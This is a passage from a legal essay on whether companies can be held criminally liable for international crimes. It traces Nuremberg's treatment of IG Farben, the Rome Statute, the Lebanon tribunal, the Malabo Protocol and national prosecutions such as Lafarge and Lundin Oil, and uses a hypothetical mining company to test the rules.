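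Step 3 has the most serious problems. The Control Council's *Law No. 9*, enacted on 30 November 1945, gave the Council legal title to all of Farben's plants and assets in Germany. The stated reasons were that Germany must never again threaten its neighbours and that Farben had "knowingly and prominently engaged in building up and maintaining the German war potential". Lawyers use "knowingly" when they assign blame. The best argument for calling the seizure a punishment under international law is that four governments, acting under a law they had made together, took all of a named company's German property because of what it had done.

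But the seizure came more than two and a half years before any judge found that Farben had broken the law, and the Control Council held no trial and did not hear the company. The reason for the seizure under Law No. 9 was rearmament, whereas the offences the judges later found were plunder and forced labour. When prosecutors charged Farben's leaders with crimes against peace, largely because of their part in rearmament, the judges acquitted all of them on that charge. So if the seizure was a punishment, it was for conduct that the court did not treat as a crime.

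Occupation policy explains the facts better. In the American zone, the Military Government's *General Order No. 2* gave similar reasons for taking control of Farben and added that its cartels had held back industry in other countries. The order applied *Law No. 52*, the Military Government's general law on blocking property, which covered the assets of the German state and of many foreign governments and residents. A later law of the Allied High Commission placed further industries under control to prevent "excessive concentration of economic power", although it also kept out owners who had furthered Nazi aggression. Farben's later history fits this policy. The Allies divided its business among BASF, Bayer, Hoechst and smaller companies, and its shareholders received shares in the successors. The old company lost its factories but survived in liquidation for decades.

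The two readings are partly compatible, since a government can break up a company both to weaken it and because it blames the company. But the seizure would be a precedent for corporate liability only if it were a legal consequence of breaking an international rule, and the Control Council did not identify one. Posner was right that the Allies dismantled Farben, but he was less convincing in treating this as the enforcement of customary law. The 1948 judgment supports his side better, because it treats companies as bound by the rule against plunder even though no court could punish them for breaking it.

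The forfeiture in the Krupp case came closer to a judicial punishment of a business. Alfried Krupp had been the firm's sole owner since 1943, so forfeiting his property would have taken the entire business. Legally, though, the penalty was on Krupp himself. It would not have worked against Farben, which had about half a million shareholders.

### Criminal organisations

The charter of the International Military Tribunal allowed it, when trying a member of a group, to declare the group a criminal organisation. It did so for the SS, the Gestapo and the security service (SD), and the leadership of the Nazi Party. These rulings might suggest that a court could condemn Farben too.

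But a declaration imposed no penalty on the organisation. It was meant to make later trials of members easier, because prosecutors would not have to prove again that the group was criminal. They still had to show that a member had joined voluntarily and had known of its criminal purposes or had taken part in its crimes. The Tribunal made no such declaration about any business.

The Farben judges applied these limits strictly and acquitted three defendants of belonging to the SS. One, Heinrich Bütefisch, was an honorary member who had refused to wear its insignia or attend its functions. Another had joined a riding unit that the earlier declaration did not cover.

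The prosecutors also tried to hold board members responsible for belonging to the company itself. Law No. 10 extended responsibility to members of a group "connected with the commission" of a crime, and the indictment described Farben as such a group. The judges rejected membership as sufficient and required proof that each man had taken part in the crime, or had known of it and approved it. That protected men whose guilt was uncertain, but it also showed how a large company can obscure responsibility. Fritz Gajewski, for example, regularly attended meetings at which colleagues reported on the acquisitions. The minutes were too brief to prove what he had heard, so the judges acquitted him of plunder, while admitting that one might "strongly suspect" more.

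### The French proposal at Rome

States had another chance to make companies answerable when they met in Rome in June and July 1998 to negotiate the statute of the International Criminal Court. France wanted the Court to have jurisdiction over legal persons, arguing in part that convicted individuals seldom have enough money to compensate their victims.

The draft that reached the Rome conference gave the court jurisdiction over every legal person except states, though this provision was in square brackets because states had not agreed on it. It could have covered political parties, liberation movements and charities as well as companies. At the start of the conference, France suggested a version closer to Nuremberg, in which judges who tried an individual could also declare the organisation behind the crime to be criminal. Unlike at Nuremberg, the organisation could then have faced penalties.

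By early July, France had narrowed the proposal to companies that mainly sought private profit. Public bodies, international organisations and non-profit associations were all excluded. Even then, the Court could have convicted a company only under these conditions:

- The prosecutor had also charged a person who controlled the company.
- The judges had convicted that person.
- The person had acted on the company's behalf, with its explicit consent and in the course of its activities.

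The third condition would have been hard to meet, since boards seldom record their consent to atrocities. The second would have recreated the difficulty in Gajewski's case at the new Court. If the judges could not establish which director had known enough, the company would also have escaped conviction. The draft UN treaty takes the opposite approach on this point.

France withdrew the proposal without a vote. The conference was running out of time, and delegates had many other disputes to settle. The principle of complementarity was also an obstacle. It allows the Court to take a case only when states are unwilling or unable to prosecute it properly themselves. Many states had no corporate criminal law in 1998, so they would have been unable to prosecute any company, and the Court might have had to take over corporate cases even from states that could have prosecuted individuals well for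 the same crimes.

This history is good evidence that states in 1998 had not agreed to try companies in an international criminal court. It is sometimes also used to show that international law does not bind companies, but it is much weaker evidence for that, since the main objections concerned procedure and national legal systems. A delegation could oppose the French text and still believe that international law prohibited companies from committing genocide. African states have since drafted the Malabo Protocol, which would give a regional court jurisdiction over companies.

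### What Article 25 allows against executives

Article 25 of the Rome Statute gives the Court jurisdiction over "natural persons", meaning human beings. It does not exempt executives. Suppose that a militia spends months driving villagers out of the district around Tarrow's mine and kills hundreds of them, which could be a crime against humanity. The manager of Tarrow Local gives the militia trucks and fuel. If the host state has joined the Statute, a prosecutor could proceed against him in several ways:

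- **Ordering the crime or committing it jointly with others.** This would apply if the manager had helped to plan the attack.
- **Aiding and abetting.** Article 25 covers providing the means for a crime, but only if the accused acts "for the purpose of facilitating" it.
- **Contributing to a crime by a group with a common purpose.** The contribution must be intentional, but it can be enough that the manager knew the group intended to commit the crime.
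- **Responsibility as a superior.** If the mine's own guards joined the attack, Article 28 could make the manager responsible for failing to stop or report them. He would have to control them effectively, and to have known of the crimes or consciously ignored clear information about them.

The words "for the purpose of" in Article 25 could make a large difference to businessmen, whose purpose is usually profit. The British convicted Tesch of supplying gas that he knew was being used to kill people. A court that read Article 25 strictly could find that a modern Tesch sold his product to make money, not to help with the killing. Lawyers disagree about whether the phrase is that strict, and national courts have applied different standards of complicity. The rule on group crimes would probably still cover a supplier like Tesch.

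The UN tribunal for Rwanda set a precedent for convicting an executive as a superior. In 2000 it convicted Alfred Musema, the director of a tea factory, of genocide and sentenced him to life imprisonment, partly for attacks in which his employees took part.

The Court would have no jurisdiction over Tarrow Local or Tarrow Mining, whatever the manager had done. The judges could imprison him, fine him and order him to pay reparations, but they could not make either company pay. The villagers would depend on his money and on the Court's trust fund for victims, which relies largely on donations. The Statute does not prevent a state from prosecuting the companies in its own courts if its law allows this.

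## International and regional courts with power to try companies

For most serious crimes, the prosecutor has to prove that the accused intended the act or knew what it would lead to. A company can intend or know things only through the people who work for it, so a court that tries a company needs a rule for deciding whose intent and knowledge count as the company's. The judges at Nuremberg never had to decide what IG Farben itself had known, because no company was a defendant there.

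One rule attributes the state of mind of its senior managers to a company. The rule works better against a small firm, whose owner makes most of the decisions, than against a large one. In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The operator's trial for manslaughter in England collapsed in 1990 because the prosecution could not show that any one senior manager was guilty.

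Some American courts add together what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank did not report the withdrawals as the law required. A federal appeals court let the jury treat the staff's combined knowledge as the bank's. This keeps a company from escaping liability merely because its departments do not share information. Combining knowledge is less useful for proving intent, since two employees who each know half the facts may not have decided to do anything wrong.

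Courts can also infer intent from a company's policy or culture. Under Australia's Criminal Code of 1995, a prosecutor can prove a company's intention by showing that its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. The Code counts actual practice as part of that culture, so a good written policy does not protect a company if everyone ignores it. But "culture" is vague, and a court may be tempted to infer a bad one from the crime itself.

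### Contempt at the Special Tribunal for Lebanon

The United Nations and Lebanon set up the Special Tribunal for Lebanon to try those responsible for the 2005 killing of former prime minister Rafic Hariri. Two Lebanese media companies, the broadcaster New TV (also known as Al Jadeed) and the newspaper publisher Akhbar Beirut, then published information about people alleged to be its secret witnesses. The Tribunal charged both with contempt, along with a journalist from each, Karma Khayat and Ibrahim Al Amin. According to International Justice Monitor's *STL Appeals Chamber Decides It Can Prosecute Legal Persons for Contempt*, the journalists faced up to seven years in prison and a fine of €100,000, but the companies could only be fined.

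The power to punish contempt came from Rule 60 *bis* of the Tribunal's rules of procedure, which the judges had written. It covered "any person" who did certain things to obstruct justice, and the judges disagreed for a year about whether that included companies, which the rule did not mention.

| Date | Who ruled | Case | Does "person" include a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | The first contempt judge | Both | Yes |
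| July 2014 | Judge Nicola Lettieri | New TV | No |
| October 2014 | Appeals Panel, by majority | New TV | Yes |
| November 2014 | Judge Lettieri | Akhbar Beirut | No |
| January 2015 | A second Appeals Panel | Akhbar Beirut | Yes |

Lettieri thought the principle of legality, under which nobody may be punished for something that was not a crime when they did it, required a narrow reading of "person". The first Appeals Panel disagreed. It found that the ordinary legal meaning of the word "can include both natural human beings and legal entities", as quoted by the American Society of International Law (ASIL). The panel also relied on the Tribunal's inherent power to protect its own proceedings and on the many countries that now punish companies. It thought corporate criminal liability was close to becoming a general principle of law, the source that Alvarez suggested might fill the gap in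 custom.

Naharnet reports that when the legality objection came up again in the second case, the second Appeals Panel replied that the first panel's decision had not created a new offence. That is true, but extending an old offence to a new class of defendants affects them much as a new offence would. A better answer is that Lebanon's own criminal code already made companies liable for crimes, so two Lebanese companies could hardly claim surprise. The legal commentator Dov Jacobs, criticising the first ruling, doubted that "person" could mean one thing in a rule about contempt and another in the Tribunal's Statute. He also thought that reasoning from a rule's purpose let judges create law to suit their own preferences.

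Lettieri then had to try both cases. International law offered no test for attributing a crime to a company, so he took one from the Lebanese code. The prosecutor had to prove that:

1. a particular person was criminally responsible;
2. at the time, that person was a director, manager or representative of the company, or an employee whom it had expressly authorised to act in its name;
3. the person committed the crime on the company's behalf or by using its means.

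This is close to the senior manager rule, and it has the same weakness that made the ferry prosecution fail. If the prosecutor cannot find a guilty individual, the company cannot be convicted.

In September 2015 Lettieri convicted Khayat of ignoring an order to take the broadcasts down and fined her €10,000, but he acquitted New TV because the prosecutor had not proved that her conduct was attributable to the company. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon's *Public Redacted Version of Judgment on Appeal* (2016), issued that March, cleared Khayat as well. In July 2016 Lettieri convicted both Akhbar Beirut and its journalist Al Amin, and a month later he fined the company €6,000 and Al Amin €20,000.

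The abstract of *The prosecution of corporations before a hybrid international criminal tribunal* describes these as the first trials of corporate defendants in the history of international criminal law. They show that such a trial is practicable, since a company can appear through lawyers, contest the charges and receive a sentence. But the precedent does not extend far beyond contempt, because a large part of the panel's reasoning was that any court must be able to stop people from exposing its witnesses. That gives no grounds for thinking that the Tribunal could have tried a company for Hariri's murder.

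The International Criminal Court also could not easily follow the example, because its offences against the administration of justice are in the Rome Statute itself, which limits the Court's jurisdiction to natural persons. Its judges therefore have no ambiguous word to interpret. The panel's remark about a general principle could apply more widely, but only two of the three judges made it, and they did not need it to decide the case.

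### The Malabo Protocol and Article 46C

In June 2014, African Union leaders adopted a protocol in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, that would give a planned African Court of Justice and Human Rights the power to try crimes. The governments that negotiated the International Criminal Court's statute in Rome had left companies out of its jurisdiction, but the African protocol expressly includes them. According to the abstract of the paper *Article 46C of the Malabo Protocol*, that article is the first treaty provision to give an international or regional criminal court jurisdiction over corporations.

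Suppose again that a militia spends months attacking the villages around Tarrow's mine, but that this time several departments of Tarrow Local are involved. Every week, the transport office lends the militia trucks. The community officer has a folder of reports about burned villages, but doesn't know where the militia gets its vehicles. The accounts department records the militia's fuel as "road maintenance". The planning office wants the villagers' land for a second pit. No single employee knows all of this. Article 46C has six clauses, which would apply as follows:

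1. **The court has jurisdiction over legal persons, except states.** Tarrow Local is covered, and so is a mining company that a government owns, since it is a separate legal person.
2. **A prosecutor may prove corporate intention by showing that it was the company's policy to do the act that constituted the offence.** The act here is supplying trucks to the militia. The prosecutor needs evidence that this was company policy, not a favour by one clerk.
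3. **The court may attribute a policy to a company if it is the most reasonable explanation of the company's conduct.** Tarrow Local has no written policy of helping the militia. But it lent the trucks every week for months and disguised the cost of the fuel, which is hard to explain otherwise.
4. **A prosecutor may prove corporate knowledge by showing that someone within the company had actual or constructive knowledge of the relevant information.** Constructive knowledge is what a person ought to have known. If the community officer had left the reports unopened, they might still count.
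5. **A company can have knowledge even if the information is divided among its staff.** The court can put the officer's folder together with the transport office's records.
6. **The company's responsibility does not exclude that of the people involved.** The prosecutor could charge the mine manager too.

The ILA Reporter calls this "non-derivative" liability, meaning that the company's guilt does not derive from a particular person's guilt. Tarrow Local would probably be acquitted under the Lebanese test, because nobody at the mine both knew about the killings and supplied the trucks, but it could be convicted under Article 46C. The article would also have dealt with the problem that let Fritz Gajewski escape conviction for plunder at Nuremberg, at least for the company.

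However, some of the clauses strongly favour the prosecution. A criminal court normally acquits if a reasonable innocent explanation remains. Tarrow Local's lawyers might say that the company lent the trucks so that the militia would leave its copper convoys alone. Read literally, clause 3 would let the judges adopt the prosecutor's account even if they found this explanation almost as plausible, because the prosecutor's account only has to be the *most* reasonable one. The judges could avoid this by using the clause to decide what counts as evidence of a policy, while still requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt.

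Clause 2 raises a different problem because its test is whether the company had a policy of doing the act. Lending trucks is an ordinary thing for a mine to do, and it becomes criminal because of how the militia uses them. The judges would therefore have to decide whether a policy of lending trucks, combined with knowledge of the killings, amounts to an intention to help with the killings. If constructive knowledge were enough, they could convict a company of complicity in crimes against humanity because its staff had carelessly failed to read the information they had. That seems too harsh for crimes this grave, though it might be acceptable for pollution.

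The article also does not address corporate groups. Clause 5 combines what the staff of "a corporation" know, but Tarrow Mining and Tarrow Local are separate corporations. If the reports about the militia had gone only to headquarters abroad, the prosecutor would have to persuade the judges to combine the knowledge of two companies. EU competition law avoids this problem by treating a parent and the subsidiary it controls as one undertaking.

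### The crimes most likely to reach companies

The Protocol covers fourteen crimes, including genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression, but a prosecutor would more often have reason to charge a company with one of the economic crimes. Kemp, in *Institutional and substantive responses to economic and transnational organised crime*, highlights corruption, money laundering, various forms of trafficking and the illicit exploitation of natural resources. One of the trafficking offences covers hazardous waste.

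The crime of illicit exploitation would worry mining companies most. It covers obtaining a contract by corruption, extracting resources without the state's agreement, and ignoring norms that protect the environment or the security of local people and staff. It also covers signing an agreement that is "clearly one-sided", so a company can't be sure how favourable a contract it may sign. The conduct must be serious enough to affect the stability of a state, a region or the African Union, so the shooting of eleven villagers at Tarrow's gate would probably not qualify on its own. A company convicted of any of these crimes could be fined and lose the property it had gained from them.

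### Why only Angola has ratified

The Protocol needs fifteen ratifications to enter into force. The Republic's *Angola Wants a Pan-African Court of Justice* reports that Angola ratified it on 30 January 2024 and deposited the document on 31 May. As of June 2026, no other state had followed, according to *The “Impunity Clause” by Another Name* (Ayuko, 2026).

The nickname in Ayuko's title refers to Article 46A *bis*, which bars the court from charging heads of state or government, and other senior officials "based on their functions", while they are in office. The Rome Statute recognises no such immunity. Ayuko describes the clause as a political bargain. The International Criminal Court had charged Omar al-Bashir while he was president of Sudan, and its case against Uhuru Kenyatta continued after he became president of Kenya. The clause was meant to reassure other leaders that they could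 safely join an African court.

If that was the plan, it has failed so far. Ayuko suspects that no immunity is generous enough to make ruling elites comfortable with a permanent criminal court in their region. The conduct of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger gives this some support. In September 2025 they announced that they were leaving the International Criminal Court, which they called an instrument of "neo-colonialist repression", yet none of them had ratified the African alternative by the following June. The clause may also have put off governments that object to immunity, but it is hard to tell how many.

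The clause would produce odd results for companies. If Tarrow Mining bribed a serving minister for its licence, the court could try the company at once but might have to wait until the minister left office to try him.

Cost is the other likely explanation. The International Criminal Court, which tries only four crimes, had a budget of about €195 million for 2025. Most African states already belong to it, so they would be paying for a second court that tried many of the same offences. They have also given limited support to their existing regional court, the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights. Amnesty International's *Africa* (2026) reports that only 34 of the African Union's 55 members have ratified the protocol that established it, and appeals for full political, legal and financial support for the court. But cost does not explain why governments have not ratified first and argued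 about money later.

Neither explanation has much to do with Article 46C. The delay is therefore poor evidence that African governments object to trying companies, but their adoption of the text in 2014 did not commit them to anything. Schettini (2026), in *Is It Time to Reconsider the Creation of an African Criminal Court?*, considers whether Angola's example might encourage others and argues that the project needs recalibrating to work. A court with jurisdiction over fewer crimes would be cheaper, and economic crimes would be worth keeping because the International Criminal Court does not cover them.

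### The call for a world court

Some campaigners want a court with jurisdiction over transnational companies everywhere. Luis Gallegos, the Ecuadorian ambassador who then chaired the Geneva treaty negotiations, advocated one in 2016, and the chair's 2017 paper mentioned the possibility. The idea found little support, according to Georgetown Law's *Overview of the Proposed Binding Treaty on Business and Human Rights*, and the drafts that followed left it out.

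The idea has since revived. In a statement after the October 2025 session, the Global Campaign to Reclaim Peoples' Sovereignty quoted Pierre Maison of La Via Campesina, a peasants' movement, as saying that Colombia, Mozambique and Palestine had supported a tribunal for the first time. Huruy (2026), in *Un tribunal pour les multinationales*, reported that the proposal had come up again at the October 2026 session and was gaining ground in Geneva. Not every campaigner has made a tribunal their main demand yet. Friends of the Earth International's *UN Binding Treaty negotiations kick off as Checkmate on corporate power nears*, issued during the 2026 session, calls for a strong treaty but does not mention a court.

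*Elements for the Statute of an International Tribunal on Transnational Corporations* (2022), by the Global Campaign to Reclaim Peoples' Sovereignty, sets out the alliance's plan. The tribunal would have its seat in the Global South and could travel to hear cases. It could try companies and the people who run them, and impose fines and prison sentences, which states would carry out. Victims would pay nothing, even if they lost, and states would fund the tribunal from a tax on the profits of transnational companies. A separate monitoring centre, run jointly by states, affected communities and campaigners, would inspect companies.

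The tribunal would normally act only after national courts had failed, but it could step in earlier if they were slow, unwilling or corrupt. It could also hear cases about harm done in a member state by a company from a non-member state. Tarrow's villagers could therefore bring their claim against Tarrow Mining even if its home state rejected the scheme. Collecting the money would be harder, because only member states would have to enforce the judgment.

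The plan's most controversial feature is that the company would bear the burden of proof. Friends of the Earth International (2018) points out that victims must currently prove both the facts and the links of control between a parent and its subsidiary or subcontractors, against an opponent with far more money and time. Presuming that a parent controls its subsidiary is a sensible response, since the parent has the documents, and EU competition law already uses a similar presumption.

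The Global Campaign would require companies and their managers to prove that they did not commit an alleged violation, in a tribunal that could send the managers to prison. This conflicts with the presumption of innocence in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the treaties the tribunal is supposed to apply. Reversing the burden of proof would be easier to defend if the tribunal could only award compensation.

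The list of applicable law is another weakness. It is open-ended and ranges from the Genocide Convention to the Paris Agreement on climate change. Most of these treaties address states, so the tribunal's judges would have to work out what each one required of a company. Ruggie made the same complaint about the Norms, but the problem is more serious here because the penalty could be imprisonment. The text that contains Article 46C at least defines its crimes.

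The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that in October 2025 the US Council for International Business and the International Organisation of Employers strongly opposed the draft treaty's liability provision, particularly because directors and shareholders might be held individually liable. That provision goes much less far than the proposed tribunal, because it would leave liability to national law, whereas the tribunal could jail directors itself. Governments would also have to give up control over prosecuting their own companies, and most of the large home states voted in 2014 against negotiating any treaty. Colombia, Mozambique and Palestine are home to few large multinationals, so a tribunal that only such states joined would have to collect most of its fines from assets beyond its members' reach.

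## National prosecutions for complicity in international crimes

Some national courts can try a mining company for helping a militia to kill villagers, which no international court can currently do. Prosecutors in France, Sweden, the Netherlands and Colombia have brought cases about businesses' role in armed conflict or repression. In these cases, soldiers, police or militias did the killing and torturing, and prosecutors accuse businesspeople of selling to them, paying them or asking for their help.

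### Jurisdiction over crimes abroad

A state can punish almost any crime committed on its own territory. For a crime committed elsewhere, it usually relies on one of the three grounds covered by TRIAL International's survey of such cases, *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review 2026* (2026). Active personality lets a state try its own nationals, which can include companies registered there. Passive personality lets it try people who harmed its nationals. Universal jurisdiction lets it try foreigners for crimes against other foreigners, because the crimes are as grave as torture, genocide or war crimes.

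Suppose again that a militia spends months driving villagers out of the district around Tarrow's mine, and that Tarrow Local supplies the militia with trucks. The home state could prosecute the parent, Tarrow Mining, as its own national if it had evidence against that company. A third country with a broad enough statute could arrest the manager of Tarrow Local while he was changing planes there.

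Many countries attach conditions to universal jurisdiction. Alex Schneiter, one of the two men on trial in Stockholm in the Lundin Oil case, is Swiss and does not live in Sweden. He argued that Sweden had no power to try him, but the Swedish Supreme Court ruled against him in 2022. In *Lundin Oil Case* (Chang, 2026), a South Sudanese lawyer explains that the courts have jurisdiction because the alleged crimes are so severe and the case is sufficiently connected to Sweden.

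FIDH's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review* (2026) counts 91 cases in 20 countries under the three grounds. Most defendants are former soldiers, officials or members of armed groups. Few are businesses, partly because some countries cannot prosecute them.

France and the Netherlands can convict a company of a crime. In France, someone who leads or represents the company must have committed the offence, so the prosecutor usually has to prove the case against a senior person too. Sweden does not convict companies, but its courts can impose a corporate fine and confiscate profits when someone commits a crime in the course of business. Germany imposes administrative fines on companies. Colombian criminal law applies only to human beings. Whether a company can be prosecuted for its part in a massacre therefore depends heavily on where it is registered, even though international law defines the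 massacre as a crime everywhere.

### What makes a supplier an accomplice

Complicity has three elements. Someone else must commit the main crime, though a court can convict the accomplice without first convicting the perpetrator. The accused must help with that crime and must do so with the required state of mind.

International courts have not settled how much help makes someone complicit in a crime, and Dumont (2026) traces their changing standards in *The Lafarge Judgement's Influence on International Criminal Law*. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia at first required a "direct and substantial" contribution, and later asked whether the help had made a significant difference to the crime. Some judges at the International Criminal Court have since rejected any specific threshold.

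For businesses, the state of mind usually matters more. The knowledge test requires only that the accused knew his conduct would help someone commit the crime. Under the purpose test, which comes from the Rome Statute, he must have acted in order to help. Dutch courts also accept conditional intent, meaning the accused knew there was a considerable chance that the crime would happen and accepted that chance.

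Suppose a dealer sells the militia thirty trucks at the normal price, in three batches of ten. He delivers the first batch in January, before the militia has attacked anyone. In April a refugee tells him that men in his trucks burned down her village, but he has no way of checking, and he delivers the second batch. By July he has read a detailed UN report on massacres in which the militia used his trucks, and he delivers the third.

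| Test | January | April | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, read strictly | Acquittal | Acquittal | Acquittal |
| Knowledge | Acquittal | Probably acquittal | Conviction |
| Conditional intent | Acquittal | Possibly conviction | Conviction |

The dealer escapes liability under the strict purpose test because he earns the same whether or not the militia attacks another village. The case against him would be stronger if he had taken a share of the loot or fitted the trucks with gun mounts for the next raid. The case against Tarrow Local would also be stronger, because its planning office wants the villagers' land for a second pit. The company gains from the expulsion itself, so a prosecutor could argue that it lent its trucks to bring it about.

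Under the purpose test, a supplier is safer from conviction the less he cares about what his customers do, which is an unattractive result. Defenders of the test can reply that the knowledge test threatens ordinary trade, since a baker who sells bread to a militia also knows that he is feeding men who burn villages. But the second element, that the help be substantial, can protect the baker, because his bread makes little difference to the attacks. A court should therefore insist on substantial help if it convicts on knowledge alone, and has less need to do so if it also requires a criminal purpose.

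### Two Dutch traders

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Saddam Hussein's government more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. The chemical has ordinary industrial uses, but Iraq made mustard gas from it and used the gas against Iranians and Iraqi Kurds. In December 2005 a court in The Hague convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years. An appeal court raised the sentence to 17 years, and the Dutch Supreme Court reduced it by six months because the proceedings had lasted too long.

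Van Anraat's position resembled that of Bruno Tesch, whom the British hanged for supplying Zyklon B. But the trial court acquitted Van Anraat of complicity in genocide, because the prosecution had not proved he knew of an intent to destroy the Kurds as a group. The same sales can therefore make a supplier an accomplice to one crime but not another, depending on how much he knew about his customer's plans.

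Guus Kouwenhoven ran timber companies in Liberia while Charles Taylor was president. Prosecutors said he imported weapons for Taylor in breach of a UN embargo and let Taylor's forces use his companies' staff and vehicles. A trial court convicted him in 2006 of breaking the embargo but acquitted him of war crimes, and an appeal court acquitted him of all charges in 2008. The Supreme Court then ordered a new appeal hearing. The judges at that hearing convicted him of complicity in war crimes in April 2017 and sentenced him to 19 years in prison. They reasoned that he had knowingly accepted the likelihood that Taylor's men would use the weapons to commit such crimes.

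Kouwenhoven was in South Africa by then. In 2020 a magistrate in Cape Town refused to extradite him because he had not committed the crimes on Dutch territory. A state may thus have jurisdiction to convict someone of crimes committed abroad but be unable to get him extradited to serve his sentence.

### Lafarge in Syria

Lafarge, a French cement company, bought a plant at Jalabiya in northern Syria in 2008 for about $680 million. Production began in 2010, a year before the civil war. The company evacuated its foreign staff in 2012 but kept the plant running with Syrian employees until Islamic State seized it in September 2014.

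To keep its cement plant in Syria open, Lafarge paid several armed groups, including Islamic State and the al-Qaeda-affiliated Nusra Front. The Whistler's *Lafarge Convicted Of Financing ISIS, Other Terror Groups* puts the payments at €5.59 million in 2013 and 2014. The money bought safe passage for workers and trucks, and raw materials from quarries the groups controlled. Eleven former Syrian employees and two campaigning organisations, Sherpa and the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, filed a criminal complaint in 2016.

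Lafarge's trial for financing terrorism took six weeks in November and December 2025. On 13 April 2026 the Paris Criminal Court convicted the company and eight executives and intermediaries. Bruno Lafont, the former chief executive, received six years in prison, and his deputy Christian Herrault received five. According to CemNet's *French court convicts Lafarge executives over Syria plant payments*, an intermediary, Firas Tlass, was sentenced in his absence to seven years.

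The French offence did not require proof that Lafarge wanted anyone to die. Dumont explains that it was enough for the company to know that the groups it was paying were terrorist, and the judges found that its executives knew this. The Brussels Times' *French cement manufacturer found guilty of financing jihadists in Syria* reports the court's view that the payments enabled the preparation of attacks, notably those of January 2015 in France.

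Lafarge argued that it had been forced to pay to protect its employees. The court called this argument "shocking", in Dumont's translation. The company had kept its Syrian staff at work in a war zone and could have removed much of the danger by closing the plant. Its defence was weaker than that of the Nuremberg industrialists, who could at least say that their own government had set their production quotas.

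The company and all eight individuals appealed. Lafont and Herrault went to prison at once but were released on 26 May to await the appeal.

#### The charge of complicity in crimes against humanity

French judges are also investigating Lafarge for complicity in crimes against humanity. The British law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that this investigation was still open. This is the more important case for international law because international law defines the main crime.

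In 2021, France's highest court, the Court of Cassation, held that an accomplice's help can consist of money, and that the accomplice need only know that the main perpetrator is committing or will commit the crime. An ordinary commercial motive is therefore not a defence. Under a strict purpose test, Lafarge could argue that it wanted to sell cement and would have preferred to pay less.

Dumont thinks the terrorism judgment makes the second case much easier, because the judges have already found that Lafarge knew of massacres by the groups it funded. The judgment probably does help with the evidence, but the finding is not final while the appeals continue. The judges in the second case would also have to decide whether the payments helped those groups commit crimes against humanity, whereas the terrorism court could convict without tracing the money to any particular killing.

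#### The American guilty plea

In October 2022, Lafarge and its Syrian subsidiary pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to provide material support to terrorist groups. They paid $778 million, mostly as forfeiture and the rest as a fine.

The French court could fine Lafarge only €1.125 million for financing terrorism, because French law limits a company's fine to five times the maximum for an individual, which is €225,000 for this offence. The court added a customs fine of €4.57 million for breaking sanctions. According to Premium Times' *Lafarge, it's former executives convicted of financing terrorism*, the company shares that fine with four executives. A conviction for complicity in crimes against humanity might not cost Lafarge much more in fines, because France caps a company's fine for that crime at €1 million, but the judges could also confiscate the company's property.

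### Chiquita in Colombia

Between 1997 and 2004, the Colombian subsidiary of the American banana company Chiquita paid about $1.7 million to the AUC, a paramilitary organisation that killed thousands of civilians. Chiquita said it made the payments to protect its workers. In 2007 it pleaded guilty in the United States to dealing with a designated terrorist group and paid a fine of $25 million.

In July 2025 a Colombian trial court in Antioquia, the region where many of the plantations were, convicted seven former executives and sentenced each to more than eleven years in prison. The decision was open to appeal.

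The offence was aggravated conspiracy, for financing the paramilitaries, not complicity in their murders. Prosecutors in both the Lafarge and Chiquita cases secured convictions by charging the payment itself, which is usually much easier to prove because companies keep accounts. But such a verdict does not hold anyone in the company responsible for the deaths, and it does little to clarify when a business becomes an accomplice to an international crime.

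### Lundin Oil in Sudan

Ian Lundin, chief executive of Lundin Oil from 1998 to 2002, and Schneiter, then its vice president, are on trial in Stockholm for complicity in war crimes. Lundin Oil, a Swedish company now called Orron Energy, led a group of companies exploring an area of southern Sudan known as Block 5A, where it struck oil in 1999.

According to the prosecution, Lundin and Schneiter asked the Sudanese government to make its army responsible for security at the site, knowing what that would involve. The army and an allied militia then fought until 2003 to take control of the area. Africanews' *Swedish court to rule in December on oil execs* (2026) lists the methods the prosecution alleges: bombing from transport planes, shooting civilians from helicopters, abducting people, looting villages and burning crops. In March 2026 the prosecutors asked for ten years in prison for Lundin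 and six for Schneiter.

Both men deny the charges. They say the company did not have the relationship with the government that the prosecutors describe, and Lundin has called the accusations "completely false".

If the prosecutors are right about the facts, the case against the two men is stronger than the case against the truck dealer. The dealer sells something that his customer misuses, whereas Lundin Oil would have asked for the military operation and needed its success in order to drill. But a request for security is not necessarily a request to attack civilians, so much depends on what the executives knew about how the Sudanese army fought, both when they first asked for protection and as the operations went on.

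The trial opened in September 2023, after investigators produced an 80,000-page report, and hearings ended on 28 May 2026. It is the longest trial in Swedish history. The court had planned to deliver its judgment on 3 December 2026, but Stockholms tingsrätt's *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan* (2026) gives a new date of 17 February 2027, because the judges need more time to write it.

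When the trial opened, prosecutors wanted to fine the company itself 3 million kronor (about $270,000) and confiscate 1.4 billion kronor of economic benefits from the alleged crimes, according to TRT World's *Two oil executives go on trial in Sweden for 'war crimes'*. Andersen (2026), in *Nu kommer nästa miljonnota i Lundinmålet*, puts the defence bill at up to 800 million kronor, and 8 Sidor's *Längsta rättegången är slut* (2026) notes that the state may have to pay this if the court acquits the two men. A prosecutor in a smaller or poorer country might hesitate to bring a case that carries that risk.

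### Amesys, Nexa and complicity through software

In 2007 the French company Amesys agreed to sell Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya a system for intercepting and analysing communications. Two human rights groups, FIDH and the French Ligue des droits de l'Homme, filed a criminal complaint in October 2011. They accused the company and its managers of complicity in the torture of people the regime had tracked down with the system.

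The Paris prosecutor saw insufficient grounds for an investigation, which would probably have ended the case in a country where only prosecutors can start one. In France, however, complainants can bring a case before an investigating judge, and a judge opened an investigation in May 2012. The prosecutor appealed against that decision and lost in January 2013, according to FIDH's *What are the facts behind the case?*

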